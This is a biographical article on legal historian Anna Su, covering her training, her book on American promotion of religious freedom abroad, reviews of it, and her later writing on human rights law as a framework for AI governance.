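# Anna Su: legal historian of human rights and writer on AI governance

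## Legal training in Manila and at Harvard, and the appointment at Toronto

Anna Su is an associate professor of law at the University of Toronto. She works on the history of international human rights law, on constitutional law, and on law and religion. Her first book, *Exporting Freedom: Religious Liberty and American Power* (2016), is a history of how the United States promoted religious freedom abroad. Since about 2020 she has also written on AI governance, by which she means the rules and institutions that govern how people build and use AI, as distinct from its technical safety.

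Human rights law connects Su's work on the history of religious freedom to AI. Some lawyers and UN officials have argued that governments should regulate AI by the human rights standards they have already accepted, and Su had by then spent a decade studying how one of those standards, religious freedom, entered international law and whose power put it there. In *Acts of Faith*, an interview for the Toynbee Prize Foundation, she told Knaap (2017) that norms and institutions stop being self-evident once scholars examine them, especially historically. In fall 2023, the University of Toronto named her a research lead at its Schwartz Reisman Institute, which studies technology and society.

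### Human rights law and the separation of church and state

International human rights law consists of the treaties, declarations, courts and monitoring bodies that set out what states owe to individuals. Its founding text is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 1948. Article 18 protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion, including the freedom to change one's religion. Su's book examines the American side of international frameworks including the Declaration, the League of Nations and the Helsinki Accords, according to LSE's *Book Review Forum* (2016).

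The Declaration is a resolution of the Assembly and does not bind states as a treaty does. Two 1966 treaties turned most of its contents into obligations for the states that ratify them. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers matters such as speech, religion, privacy and fair trial, and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers matters such as work, health and education. Both came into force in 1976. The United States has ratified only the first.

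The design of the covenants makes enforcement weak. There is no world court of human rights where a person can sue a government. Each covenant has a committee of independent experts that reads periodic reports from the states and publishes its criticisms. The committees can also hear complaints from individuals, but only against states that have separately agreed to this, and they cannot make a government act on their findings. Regional courts in Europe, the Americas and Africa issue binding judgments, but only against states that accept their authority, and they too depend on governments to comply. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on national courts and legislatures, and on publicity. The covenants also address only states, so a company is subject to them only through the laws a state passes to regulate it.

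The separation of church and state, by contrast, is a rule in national constitutions that forbids a government to establish or sponsor a religion. In the United States it rests on the opening clause of the First Amendment, which the Supreme Court read as a "wall of separation" in *Everson v. Board of Education* (1947). A second clause protects the free exercise of religion. International human rights law does not require separation, so a country can have religious freedom without it. Denmark, for example, has an official church and can still meet its obligations under the first covenant, so long as it leaves people of other faiths free to practice them. The distinction matters here because Su began her doctoral research on separation and ended it on religious freedom.

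### Manila, 2001 to 2007

Su comes from the Philippines. In her August 2023 CV, she lists a bachelor's degree in political science from Ateneo de Manila University (2001) and a Juris Doctor from Ateneo Law School (2005). She graduated from the law school with honors and won its award for the most distinguished graduate.

Philippine law students read many American cases because the Philippine constitution has its own provision on the separation of church and state. Su told Knaap that she and her classmates learned the doctrine but none of its background. The provision seemed to need no explanation, given the history of abuses by Spanish clergy. She did not yet know that President William McKinley had insisted on separation in his instructions to the commission that was to legislate for the islands under American rule. She arrived at Harvard expecting to repeat what she had studied in Manila,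 but found that Americans had argued over the separation of church and state since the country's founding. When a listener at a Yale conference asked whether it was in the Philippines that she had learned her critical view of American colonialism, she answered, "I only learned all of this when I got to the US."

Su worked in Manila as a junior associate at the firm of Zambrano & Gruba from October 2005 to May 2006, then as a law clerk to Artemio Panganiban, chief justice of the Philippine Supreme Court, in 2006-2007. When the University of Toronto announced her appointment in 2014, it said she had also worked on litigation against the Marcos family and on environmental cases against mining companies.

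### Harvard and the question of the LLM

She went to Harvard Law School in 2007 for the LLM, a one-year master's program meant for lawyers with foreign degrees. Published profiles differ on whether she holds the degree. Toronto's 2014 announcement lists an LLM, as does Emory University's *Anna Su*, a profile from the law and religion center where she has been a fellow. In her CV, Su writes "fulfilled program requirements" beside the LLM, and the University of Toronto's *Anna Su*, her current faculty page, has "waived."

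Those two notes describe the same thing. Under Harvard Law School's *Application Instructions for the S.J.D. Program* (2024), an LLM student who applies for the doctorate may waive the master's degree. Harvard charges a full year's tuition for each degree it awards, but a student who waives the LLM can count that year's tuition towards the doctorate and pay only $500 in tuition for the first doctoral year. The waiver does not affect admission. If the rules were similar in 2008, as her CV suggests, Su finished the work of the LLM but does not hold the degree.

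Su's doctorate is the SJD, or Doctor of Juridical Science, which Harvard Law School calls its most advanced law degree and intends for people who want to become legal academics. It is a research degree, closer to a PhD than to the JD with which lawyers qualify. Under the present rules, a candidate spends the first year in residence, reading in three or four fields, and then takes an oral examination on them. The candidate next writes a prospectus, gives two presentations to a colloquium of faculty and fellow candidates, and finally completes and defends the dissertation. Most dissertations are about 250 to 300 pages long. The principal supervisor must be a tenured member of the law faculty. Applicants also submit the long paper they wrote for the LLM, and Su found her dissertation subject while researching hers.

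### How the dissertation arose

In her LLM paper, Su asked how an Islamic state could exist within a federal Philippines. Muslims in the south of the country had long sought autonomy or independence, some of them by armed struggle, and Su had grown up with the conflict in the news. Many commentators at the time held that the government could not grant what some Muslim groups wanted because the constitution required the separation of church and state. Su was more interested in how those groups would defend their demands under Islamic law, which she had found nowhere to study in the Philippines. She read Muslim legal thinkers of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries on how Islam might come to terms with modernity.

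Su told Knaap that during this reading she came across an appeal by Filipino Muslim leaders to the US Congress. They asked not to be included in the soon-to-be independent Philippines because they thought themselves too different from the rest of the country and wanted their own state. Congress did not act on the appeal. Su said that this got her started and that she wanted to understand the motives of the people involved and "get a sense of the paths not taken."

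She dates the appeal to 1945, both here and in her conversation with Turek (2016), *5 Questions for Anna Su on her new book "Exporting Freedom"*. That date is doubtful, because the appeal that best fits her description was made in 1935, eleven years before the Philippines became independent on July 4, 1946. Yegar (2002), in *Between Integration and Secession*, describes a meeting on March 18, 1935 at Dansalan, now Marawi City, where 120 leaders of the Maranao, a Muslim people of Mindanao, signed a petition to President Roosevelt and Congress. They wrote that the islands held two peoples with different religions and customs, and asked Washington to separate the Muslim territories from the rest. The United States preferred the idea of one people in one country. The Philippine Commonwealth, the self-governing stage before independence, began that November and included the Muslim south.

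The Inquirer's *Historical significance of July 4, 1946 to Moros* (2015) gives the same day for the petition but counts 189 signatories. It also records earlier appeals, from Sulu in 1921 and Zamboanga in 1924, and a 1946 letter in which a congressman from Sulu asked the US Congress to investigate the treaty of independence. So 1945 is probably a slip for 1935, which changes little in Su's story. But she may have had another document in mind, since she spoke to Turek of "repeated requests."

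Another petition that Yegar describes shows why this material would interest a student of church and state. In July 1934, two hundred leading Maranaos asked the American governor-general in a letter for both a legal guarantee of religious freedom and recognition of Muslim law. A government committed to separating church and state can readily grant the first request but has much more difficulty with the second, the same difficulty from which the LLM paper had started.

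Events in the United States led Su to extend the project beyond the Philippines. She told Knaap that when she arrived, Iraq seemed to be the only thing people cared about, and one of the big questions was whether Islam and democracy were compatible. Her supervisor, the Harvard law professor Noah Feldman, had gone to Iraq to advise the Coalition Provisional Authority, the American-led body that governed the country after the invasion. Su said his experience was always in the background, but she does not claim that he set the topic. She opposed the invasion and said that learning the history made her arguments against it better informed.

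The Supreme Court was meanwhile deciding in *Boumediene v. Bush* whether foreign prisoners at Guantanamo Bay had a constitutional right to challenge their detention. Guantanamo is formally Cuban soil under full American control, so the justices had to ask how far the Constitution reaches beyond the country's borders. They turned to the Insular Cases, early twentieth-century rulings on the territories the United States took after its war with Spain, including the Philippines. The Court had held in those cases that the Constitution did not apply in full in such places and guaranteed their inhabitants only certain fundamental protections. In June 2008 the majority in *Boumediene* concluded from them that the Constitution's reach depends on practical circumstances as well as formal sovereignty, and ruled for the prisoners. Su found it striking that lawyers were using colonial-era cases to argue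 about Guantanamo, and said the question of empire was "in a rather bizarre way, back in fashion."

Her study would now run from the Philippines after 1898 to Iraq after 2003. She first planned to explain why the United States kept exporting the separation of church and state in particular, and to compare how it did so through annexation or imposition, the spread of international norms, and American advisers who helped other countries write constitutions. This proved too big. She changed the theme from separation to religious freedom rather late. She also dropped a planned chapter on the Second Vatican Council because, she told Turek, she had to keep to law and lawmaking, and the chapter became a separate short paper.

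### Between law and history

While she was a doctoral candidate, Su returned to the conflict that had prompted her LLM paper. From July 2009 to June 2010 she was legal consultant on constitutional matters to the Philippine government's panel in its talks with the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, the largest of the Muslim armed groups. A biographical note from the Baldy Center (2013) places this work before Harvard, but according to the dates in her CV, she did it in the middle of her doctorate. The Philippine Supreme Court had struck down a draft agreement with the Front as unconstitutional in October 2008, so any new agreement had to comply with the constitution. In the summer of 2009 she also interned at Gisha, an Israeli organization that does legal work on Palestinians' freedom of movement.

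At Harvard, Su struggled with what form her dissertation should take. She wanted to be a law professor, and law schools have their own expectations of the people they hire. But she thought her material would not work as a law review article or a series of them, and at first she had no idea how to write a history dissertation. In the third year, candidates presented their projects to everyone, including supervisors. Su's audience debated how she should proceed, and she remembers "a clear law-history divide." The historian David Armitage later told her that she would have to find a way to satisfy both camps. "I figured I would just write a book," she told Knaap.

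A book gave her room to discuss what historians had written on each of her periods. While writing, she consulted two of them, Erez Manela on the Wilson years and Samuel Moyn on the 1970s. The book also let her end with an argument about what governments should do now, which she attributes to her role as a legal academic. It took more time, and she threw away one very long draft that had taken an entire summer.

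She received the SJD in 2013 with a dissertation, "The Law on Religious Liberty and the Rise of American Power," which won Harvard's Laylin Prize for writing in international law. In 2013-2014 she held a postdoctoral fellowship at the Baldy Center for Law and Social Policy, part of the law school at Buffalo, New York. According to the Baldy Center, she planned to turn the dissertation into a book and to study how far the First Amendment applies outside the United States, a question close to the one the Court had faced in *Boumediene*.

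Toronto's law faculty appointed Su to a tenure-track post from July 1, 2014. Since July 2017 she has also held a courtesy appointment to the graduate faculty of the university's history department, while her post remains in law.

Sources differ on when Su became an associate professor. Knaap introduces her with that title in an August 2017 interview, but Su dates the promotion to July 2019 and gives her rank from 2014 until then as assistant professor. Her profile in the directory Women Also Know History supports the later date, since it lists an article as forthcoming in 2019 and still gives the lower rank. So does the 2017 interview, in which Su mentions a longer project on international courts that she hopes to begin "perhaps after tenure." She was still an associate professor in 2026.

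## Exporting Freedom and her other work on religion, rights and American power

*Exporting Freedom* examines why the United States promoted religious freedom and the separation of church and state in the Philippines after 1898 and again in Iraq after 2003. Su told Turek that the country promoted religious freedom abroad as an integral part of becoming a global power. She adds that many international laws on religious freedom have American origins.

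Su finds interest and principle together in each episode, because many Americans cared about religious freedom for its own sake. She rejects both the view that religious freedom is a neutral norm belonging to no country in particular and the view that American talk of it merely disguised material interests. Wheatley (2016), in *Exporting Freedom and the Power of Religious Freedom*, explains that Su treats religious freedom as an ideology that gave Americans a justification for intervening and also shaped what they tried to achieve. Su calls this history imperial, but she defines imperialism as "seeing the world from a position of power and acting accordingly" (quoted in Weinberger 2016, *Religions Among Nations*), which covers treaty-making as well as colonies.

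The justification changed over the century. American officials spoke of a civilizing mission in the Philippines, of building a democracy in occupied Japan, and of human rights in the 1970s. Su told Knaap that it is "lazy and untrue" to say everything merely repeats the past, and that one of her hardest tasks was to work out what the shift to human rights had changed.

### The six cases

The book has six case studies: the Philippines, the League of Nations, Franklin Roosevelt's wartime diplomacy and the founding of the UN, occupied Japan, the human rights policy of the 1970s, and Iraq. Some reviewers count seven, probably because they treat the International Religious Freedom Act of 1998 separately. The political scientist Daniel Philpott does so in a 2016 review for The Immanent Frame, a scholarly blog about religion and public life. The act makes promoting religious freedom an aim of American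 diplomacy and requires a yearly report on every other country. Su relied mainly on officials' papers, the Congressional Record and published State Department documents for all these episodes.

The United States granted the Philippines religious freedom but not independence. The Catholic Church owned much of the best land, which Filipinos resented. The American administration wanted to win goodwill by redistributing the land, but its treaty with Spain and the suspicions of American Catholics limited what it could do. President Theodore Roosevelt sent the colonial governor, William Howard Taft, to negotiate at the Vatican. The talks were inconclusive, but Weinberger reports that Pope Leo XIII later created an autonomous Philippine church hierarchy and, in Su's view, effectively endorsed American rule.

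American policy in the Muslim south was at first more permissive. According to McIvor (2018), in *Religious Freedom and the Politics of Empire*, an 1899 treaty with the sultan of Sulu accepted slavery and polygamy as part of the religious practice of the Moros, the Muslims of the southern islands. Leonard Wood, who governed Moro Province in the early 1900s, reversed this policy. Danchin (2016), in *Exceptional and Universal?*, finds Su's pages on Wood among the most telling in the book. Wood abolished the religious courts, denied that local chiefs ruled by divine right, and left the sultan with only religious authority. He insisted throughout that the Moros were free to worship. He understood religious freedom as private belief and ritual, so he could grant it while dismantling a political order based on Islam.

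The League of Nations chapter covers Woodrow Wilson's attempt to write religious liberty into the settlement after the First World War. He was largely responsible for its inclusion in the treaties that protected minorities and in the League's rules for mandates, the former German and Ottoman territories that the victors administered. The victors did not accept the same obligations themselves. Franklin Roosevelt made freedom of worship one of his Four Freedoms, the war aims he announced in 1941. Weinberger points out that freedom of worship had little effect on wartime policy and returned only in planning for the peace. The Universal Declaration of 1948 then gave the right to individuals rather than to minorities as groups, which Danchin traces partly to the American tradition of individual constitutional rights.

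In the 1970s, chiefly to help Soviet Jews, Congress passed the Jackson-Vanik Amendment, which denied normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration. Zubovich notes, in one of the two reviews that LSE published, that the Soviet Union classed Jews as a nationality, so Americans first had to think of them as a religious group. American negotiators also put a reference to religion into the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. Philpott points out that these policies had the unforeseen effect of bringing domestic religious groups into foreign policy, and that the groups' lobbying led to the 1998 act.

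### Japan: a fixed rule from an unsettled debate

According to The Immanent Frame's *Religious freedom, past and future*, American diplomats convinced Japanese policymakers in the late nineteenth century, decades before the occupation, that guaranteeing religious freedom would prove their country civilized. But the government also combined Shinto ritual with the rites of the imperial house and classed the result, State Shinto, as a civic duty. It could then require every Japanese person to take part, whatever their religion.

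The American occupiers believed that this system had made the war possible. They had to reclassify State Shinto as a religion before they could separate it from the state. Their Shinto Directive of December 1945 ended all state support for Shinto and all official endorsement of, or participation in, its rituals. A Japanese committee on constitutional reform saw no need to replace the existing constitution, so the Americans wrote their own draft. It separated church and state and made the emperor a secular symbol of the nation. Su attributes Japan's acceptance to a "palpable asymmetry of power."

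Americans had not settled what separation of church and state meant in their own country. The Supreme Court endorsed a "wall of separation" in *Everson* in 1947, but the justices voted five to four to let a New Jersey school board refund bus fares to the parents of Catholic school pupils. The Japanese constitution, which came into force that May, forbids any spending of public money for the benefit of religious institutions. Su told Knaap that the American arguments "didn't travel to Japan," which received "a very ossified version of religious freedom" with no room for other interpretations.

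She is less certain why. The Americans may not have thought about it, since Japan had no quarrel between Protestants and Catholics like the one behind the American cases. They may have wanted a strict rule because of the emperor's role in the war, or they may have had a narrow idea of what a proper religion was. General Douglas MacArthur, who headed the occupation, was not neutral. According to *Is Religious Freedom a Bad Idea?*, a review in The Nation of Su's book and two others, he saw no conflict between religious freedom and spreading Christianity, and he decreed that the first nonmilitary visitors to Japan should be Christian missionaries.

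Su told Knaap that the Japanese Supreme Court relaxed the strict rule in 1997 and acknowledged that absolute separation is impossible. She probably meant 1977, when the court used that reasoning to let the city of Tsu pay for a Shinto groundbreaking ceremony. In 1997, the court ruled against a prefecture that had given public money to shrines.

### Iraq: from the 2004 interim law to the 2005 constitution

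The chapter on Iraq covers the Transitional Administrative Law, the interim constitution of March 2004. Su chose it over the permanent constitution because it was the one Americans helped draft. By then, she told Knaap, only the Christian right was pressing for religious freedom in Iraq, whereas in 1900 most American Protestants would have used the same language. An essay in The Immanent Frame about Saba Mahmood's work, apparently written by Su, adds that secular human rights organizations also lobbied for a secular interim constitution. It notes that the evangelical groups were arguing at home that the United States was founded as a Christian nation.

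American officials considered leaving Islam out of Iraq's interim law. Su finds this remarkable, since they had promised that Iraqis would write their own constitution and every Iraqi faction agreed that Islam should be the official religion. The factions disagreed about Islam's role in legislation. Some Shia parties wanted it to be the fundamental source of law, and the Kurds wanted it to be one source among several. The interim law made it "a source." It also barred any law that contradicted the agreed tenets of Islam, the principles of democracy or the rights listed in the document, which put the three on an equal footing.

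Su told Knaap that the religious freedom provision in the 2005 constitution "is a copy" of the one in the interim law. This is nearly right. The constitution repeats the guarantee of full religious rights for all individuals almost word for word, adding only the names of three minorities, Christians, Yazidis and Mandean Sabeans. It also keeps the three-part bar on legislation. But its drafters strengthened the clause on Islam by making the religion "a foundation source" of law. Danchin describes that wording as a compromise between the Shia and Kurdish positions, though he dates it to the 2004 negotiations.

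It is hard to say how much of this was due to the Americans. Su criticizes "the sheer arrogance" of deciding what Iraq needed without asking whether Iraqis wanted it. She is "pretty sure" that some guarantee of religious freedom would have entered the constitution anyway, because many Iraqis knew and valued human rights law, but she thinks the equal status of Islam and democracy might not have appeared without the United States. She also reports the criticism that the guarantee is ornamental, since it had produced no court cases by 2017. She concludes in the book that the survival of Islam as the state religion showed "the limits, not the ambitions, of American power."

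### Whether governments should promote religious freedom

Philpott describes an "orthodox" view, in which the United States has carried a universal ideal to the world, and a "revisionist" one, in which religious freedom is a product of Western history that serves American power. The revisionists include the political scientist Elizabeth Shakman Hurd and the anthropologist Saba Mahmood, who each published a book on the subject at about the time Su published hers. Su told Knaap she would place herself "somewhere in the middle."

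Hurd objects in *Beyond Religious Freedom* (2015) that a government cannot protect religion without deciding what counts as religion. It then favors the leaders and doctrines it recognizes over religion as people live it, and treats conflicts with many causes as religious. Her example is the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim people in Myanmar who face persecution as supposed foreigners and economic rivals as well as for their faith. She argues that foreign campaigns for their religious rights mark them out as Muslims and make the state less likely to accept them as citizens.

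In *Religious Difference in a Secular Age* (2015), Mahmood applies a related argument to Egypt's Coptic Christians and Baha'is. A secular state promises to stay out of religion, but it must regulate religions to treat them equally. Because it also claims to represent the nation, it tends to favor the majority. In her account, Western pressure on behalf of Egypt's minorities has deepened the divisions it was supposed to reduce.

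Su calls Hurd's points "fair critiques" and accepts much of what Mahmood writes about secularism. She still defends religious freedom because she thinks it is good and that everyone should have it. Governments promote other human rights, and she sees no reason to leave this one out. In an undated paper, *What is Religious Freedom Good For?*, she calls it "an endangered right and principle" and cites killings and expulsions by ISIS. She does not think its colonial past is reason enough to abandon it. In *Su on Wenger's Religious Freedom* (2018), a review of a history by Tisa Wenger, she agrees with Wenger that religious freedom is not necessarily imperial. Wenger shows that marginalized groups in the United States and its colonies also used it to defend themselves.

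McIvor considers Su the most optimistic of the authors she reviews and objects that Su accepts the terms of the debate too readily. The book cites a finding that 33 percent of 198 countries and territories have high levels of religious hostilities. Such a count requires researchers to identify which hostilities are religious, and Hurd argues that this labeling can itself make conflicts worse. Su replies that Hurd leaves it unclear what anyone should do, but this does not answer Hurd's point, because a policy can do harm even if nobody has a better one.

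She has a better answer in the distinction she drew for Knaap between writing religious freedom into another country's constitution and the State Department's usual work under its ambassador for religious freedom. The department speaks up for imprisoned dissenters, meets foreign counterparts and funds cooperation between faiths. She considers this work "relatively benign." A diplomat can ask for a prisoner's release without describing a whole conflict as religious, but this does little for an entire people facing persecution, such as the Rohingya.

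Philpott, objecting from the other side, finds Su's emphasis on power convincing for the three military occupations but not for policy since 1998, a period in which religious freedom has usually lost out to trade and counterterrorism. American officials have taken up the cause of persecuted Baha'is in Iran and Christians in Pakistan, which has little connection to American power. He also argues that the history of American foreign policy cannot show whether religious freedom is a universal right, which is a question for philosophy and theology. He is right, and the same point applies equally to critics who infer from the right's Western origins that it is merely Western. *In Defense of Religious Freedom* (Philpott and Shah, 2016) responds to those critics directly. Su's position needs only the weaker claim that the people who put the right into international law were not neutral, and her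 evidence supports that.

### Reviews and replies

Several reviewers thought the book did too little to explain how the idea of religious liberty changed. Zubovich finds that "religious liberty" means much the same in Su's chapter on Iraq as in her chapter on the Philippines, although its meaning in the United States changed greatly between those periods. He notes that many of her officials, including Wood, MacArthur, and Franklin and Eleanor Roosevelt, were Episcopalians, whose church was among the Protestant churches that grew more liberal during the century. From the 1970s, evangelicals and conservative Catholics and Jews gained influence and tied religious liberty to missionary work and opposition to secularism. He suggests it may be time to retire the term "religious liberty". The Nation's reviewer also doubts that there was one stable American tradition, and finds some of the portraits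 of officials, especially Wilson's, too flattering.

Su has partly answered this objection, though not in a reply to either reviewer. In 2017 she described to Knaap a "provincialization of religious freedom," in which a shared national ideal became mainly the concern of Christians. Her account is close to Zubovich's history, but she draws a different conclusion. She regrets that religious freedom now makes sense only to believers, and she does not want to give it up.

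Pearson, in the other LSE review, mostly praises the book. She observes that other scholars have treated each episode in more detail, but thinks the episodes together reveal a neglected side of American policy. She is interested in how far a country may depart from the American model, and asks whether a constitution that declares Iraq Islamic compromises religious freedom if it leaves the rights of minorities intact. She credits Su with criticizing the use of a single model for all countries without resorting to relativism.

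Weinberger finds it hard to generalize from the cases, except to say that religious freedom mattered to policymakers. If there is a pattern, he thinks, it is that religious freedom received most attention when it was most useful, as in governing the Philippines and Japan. He also asks what the policies did for people on the ground, for example whether the reference to religion in the Helsinki agreement helped Soviet dissidents. Su had conceded this limit to Turek, saying that the effects on ordinary people and the role of Christian groups would have to wait for another book. She told Knaap that she had worried about writing history from the top down, but that an account of how governments make laws and constitutions "has to be a top-down story." Her argument justifies her choice of sources but leaves open whether the exported laws protected anyone, which matters to her case for continuing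 the policy.

People often ask Su whether a book about the United States exaggerates American influence. She replied to Knaap that the twentieth century was, for better or worse, the American century. Britain also promoted religious liberty, but British missionaries often worked against their government's policy, while American missionaries and officials were closely connected. She also thinks that no other developed country has made spreading religious liberty so much a part of its identity.

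The blog *Religion in American History* ran a forum of four reviews of Su's book in 2016. In *Exporting Law, Exporting Freedom*, Oraby (2016) places the book among recent works that question whether religious freedom is a timeless and neutral right. Way (2016), whose review, also titled *Exporting Freedom*, closed the forum, made the most specific requests. She wanted more on the progressive Protestant theology that made "Christian civilization" seem a duty. She also wanted more on how Americans' idea of empire changed, since Su confines most of her discussion of Eisenhower's religious Cold War to a single paragraph. Finally, she asked for cases where the United States did not use religious freedom. In her own research on Iran, she had found little sign of it before the Carter administration. The lack of such cases is a serious gap, because six cases chosen for the presence of religious freedom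 cannot explain why American leaders promoted it in some places and not in others.

Su formally responded to critics in "Saving Faith" (2016), which closed a forum on the book in the journal *Critical Analysis of Law*. The other contributors were Danchin, Mahmood and the historian Samuel Moyn (*the new ancient legal history special*, 2016). Danchin reads the book as confirming that religious liberty is inseparable from politics and power. Philpott, who counts Danchin among the leading revisionists, places the book between the two camps. Su told Knaap that some critical scholars were disappointed that she did not go far enough.

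### Civil suits for grave abuses

After the book, Su wrote about another part of human rights history in "The Rise and Fall of Universal Civil Jurisdiction", published in *Human Rights Quarterly* in 2019. Universal civil jurisdiction allows victims of the most serious violations of international law to sue for damages in any country's courts, wherever the abuse took place and whatever the nationality of those involved. Its nearest equivalent in practice is the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 American law that lets foreigners sue in federal court over certain breaches of international law. Lawyers revived it in 1980, when a New York appeals court allowed a Paraguayan family to sue a Paraguayan police officer over the torture and death of a relative.

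Su explained the project to Knaap while still working on it. She was frustrated by the attention that lawyers and the public gave to the International Criminal Court, which she thought had achieved little since its founding in 2002. In her view, the turn to criminal trials had led people to overlook other means to the same ends, such as civil liability: "We're not thinking about it because everybody is fixated on international criminal accountability." She did not dismiss the court, but she wanted another remedy within the legal system, so she proposed reviving the Alien Tort Statute or something like it.

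In civil suits, victims can act without waiting for a prosecutor and can win compensation, which criminal trials may not allow. In the 1990s a jury in Hawaii awarded nearly $2 billion to almost 10,000 victims of the Marcos government in the Philippines, though they have collected only a small part of it.

But a preoccupation with criminal law cannot fully explain the decline. In *Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum* (2013), the US Supreme Court largely closed the Alien Tort Statute to suits over conduct abroad. State immunity is another obstacle. British judges ruled in 1999 that the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet could face extradition on torture charges, but in 2006 British judges ruled that immunity blocked a civil claim for torture against Saudi Arabia and its officials. More interest from scholars would not by itself have removed either barrier.

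### The Catholic Church and the American Constitution

The article on Catholicism grew out of the chapter on the Second Vatican Council that Su dropped from her book. It ends with *Dignitatis Humanae*, the council's 1965 declaration on religious freedom. Su explained to Turek that the declaration recognized every person's right to religious freedom and abandoned the earlier teaching that the state had to establish Catholicism to protect religious truth.

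In *Catholic Constitutionalism from the Americanist Controversy to Dignitatis Humanae*, Su (2016) argues that the US Constitution was a crucial influence on the Church's attitude from the late nineteenth century, when Catholics became a powerful social force in the United States. Many accounts of the declaration concentrate instead on the years just before the council and on John Courtney Murray, an American Jesuit who had defended the American arrangement and helped draft the text.

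The controversy in her title took place in the 1890s, when some American bishops praised their country's separation of church and state as good for Catholicism. In 1895 Leo XIII, the pope with whom Taft later negotiated over the Philippines, acknowledged that the Church was thriving in America but denied that the country offered the best model for it. In 1899 he condemned a set of opinions under the name "Americanism." A colonial government imposed separation on the Church in Manila, whereas the change in Rome took some seventy years and came about largely through argument among Catholics. The change in Rome is therefore an example of American influence that did not depend on military occupation.

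## The move to AI and the 2022 article on human rights law

Su was working on technology before she held any post that required it. In April 2017 she told Knaap that she had some shorter projects under way on technology and international human rights. On February 12, 2020, she gave a lunchtime talk at the University of Toronto's Centre for Ethics with the same title as her later published article. The abstract, in the University of Toronto's *Ethics at Noon, Ethics of AI in Context*, describes the paper as "largely a mapping exercise." Su also lists two presentations of it in Israel for May 2020, which the organizers had to postpone because of the pandemic.

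The Schwartz Reisman Institute made her one of its four faculty fellows in 2021, supporting research she had already begun. During the two-year fellowship she studied how human rights could help govern AI and developed a course called "New Technologies and International Law." According to the University of Toronto Faculty of Law, she taught it in 2022-23 with Dafna Dror-Shpoliansky, who had earlier spoken at an institute event that Su moderated.

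The Schwartz Reisman Institute has extended Su's term as research lead, which her August 2023 CV gives as 2023 to 2025. The institute's *Eight research leads drive SRI's mission forward with new projects* includes her among six leads with renewed terms for 2025-26, and the institute still listed her in November 2026. Her plans for 2025-26 included research on the law of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and a working group on regulating therapy and legal chatbots. In 2026 she invited researchers to join a Rights & AI Network, which is to examine how AI systems are affecting human rights frameworks.

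### Ethics codes and the case for law

The article that came out of the 2020 talk, *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance* (Su, 2022), appeared in the journal *Law, Technology and Humans* in November 2022. It starts with the spread of AI ethics codes. By April 2020 one inventory listed 167 statements of principle from companies, governments and professional bodies. Su thinks many of them are so general that they are almost meaningless. Some critics also doubted the companies' motives. Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after a public backlash over its work on Project Maven, a US Defense Department program to analyze drone imagery. Many people accused the company of merely reacting to the criticism.

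Advocates of a "human rights-based approach" proposed relying on existing law instead. In the Toronto Declaration of May 2018, a group of academics and civil liberties organizations called on states and companies to meet the human rights responsibilities they already had. Su observes that few of these advocates had explained what the approach would involve in practice, or how to tell whether it was better. She gives three advantages of human rights law and three objections to it, and concludes that it has a place in AI governance but that people should approach it with "tempered expectations."

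### What counts as fair

Companies promise that their systems will be fair, but the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has counted at least 21 definitions of fairness, each with its own political assumptions. Su thinks the biggest advantage of human rights law is that it limits what such terms can mean, though she doesn't claim that it settles them. Activists, governments and judges have argued for decades over what equality, non-discrimination and the right to health require, and bodies such as the European Court of Human Rights have given authoritative answers. In her view, this history gives the terms a legitimacy that no company can give to a code it writes in-house. She answers the charge that human rights are a Western imposition by pointing out that national courts have adapted the terms to local conditions.

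A hypothetical case shows how much choice remains. Suppose a court uses software to label defendants as high or low risk, and in each of two groups, 60 percent of those labeled high risk reoffend, as do 10 percent of those labeled low risk. Each label then corresponds to the same risk in both groups. But if half of the first group reoffends and only a fifth of the second, the software has to label 80 of every 100 people in the first group high risk and only 20 of every 100 in the second. Among people who do not reoffend, it wrongly flags 32 of 50 in the first group (64 percent) and 8 of 80 in the second (10 percent). The software is fair by one common definition and very unfair by another. Unless the predictions are perfect, no adjustment can satisfy both definitions while the groups reoffend at different rates.

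The European Court of Human Rights would ask whether the difference in treatment had an objective and reasonable justification. The government would then have to defend its choice, which an ethics code does not require. But this test does not tell a designer beforehand which definition to adopt. Su hopes the law will help designers in advance as well as the people who later hold companies to account, but she has much stronger grounds for expecting it to help the second group.

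### AI nationalism and regulatory arbitrage

The investor Ian Hogarth uses the term "AI nationalism" to describe governments treating AI as a strategic asset and promoting their own companies. Su cites an interview in which the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said that France had to be among the leaders in AI to defend its own approach to privacy. Governments in such a race have little incentive to agree on common rules. Without them, companies can engage in regulatory arbitrage by moving an activity to the country with the weakest rules. Su proposes human rights law as a shared framework, with more specific rules beneath it for particular uses such as facial recognition or medical diagnosis. She expects this to solve only part of the problem.

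Su gives no example of a company that moved its work to escape a rule, so it is hard to tell how large the problem is. The human rights framework is also less widely shared than she implies. Of the two 1966 covenants, the United States has ratified only the one on civil and political rights, and China only the one on economic, social and cultural rights. Both have ratified the UN convention against racial discrimination, which gives them some common ground on biased algorithms but not on privacy. China's first national statement on AI ethics refers to human rights, which Su considers significant. But the reference is weak evidence of agreement, because the same government uses facial recognition against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in Xinjiang, as she describes elsewhere in the article.

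Her argument about who takes part is stronger. Europeans and North Americans wrote many of the ethics guidelines, and one survey she cites found none from Africa or Latin America. States from both regions already sit in UN human rights bodies, and many of their citizens can bring complaints to a regional court, so they can take part without an invitation from a technology company.

### Companies and the UN Guiding Principles

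Human rights treaties bind states, but in countries such as the United States, Britain and Canada most AI development is private. Elsewhere it can be difficult to separate state and private development. Su gives the example of SenseNets, a Chinese company whose facial recognition products became part of the surveillance system in Xinjiang. Another Chinese company, SenseTime, held 49 percent of SenseNets, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology formed a research partnership with SenseTime in 2018.

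Su turns to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights for a framework that covers both governments and companies. John Ruggie drew them up as a special representative of the UN secretary-general and issued them in 2011. Under the principles, states have a duty to protect people from abuses by businesses, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, and victims should have access to a remedy. A company should avoid causing or contributing to harm, and address any harm that results. If a business partner causes harm that is directly linked to the company's products or services, the company should try to prevent or reduce it.

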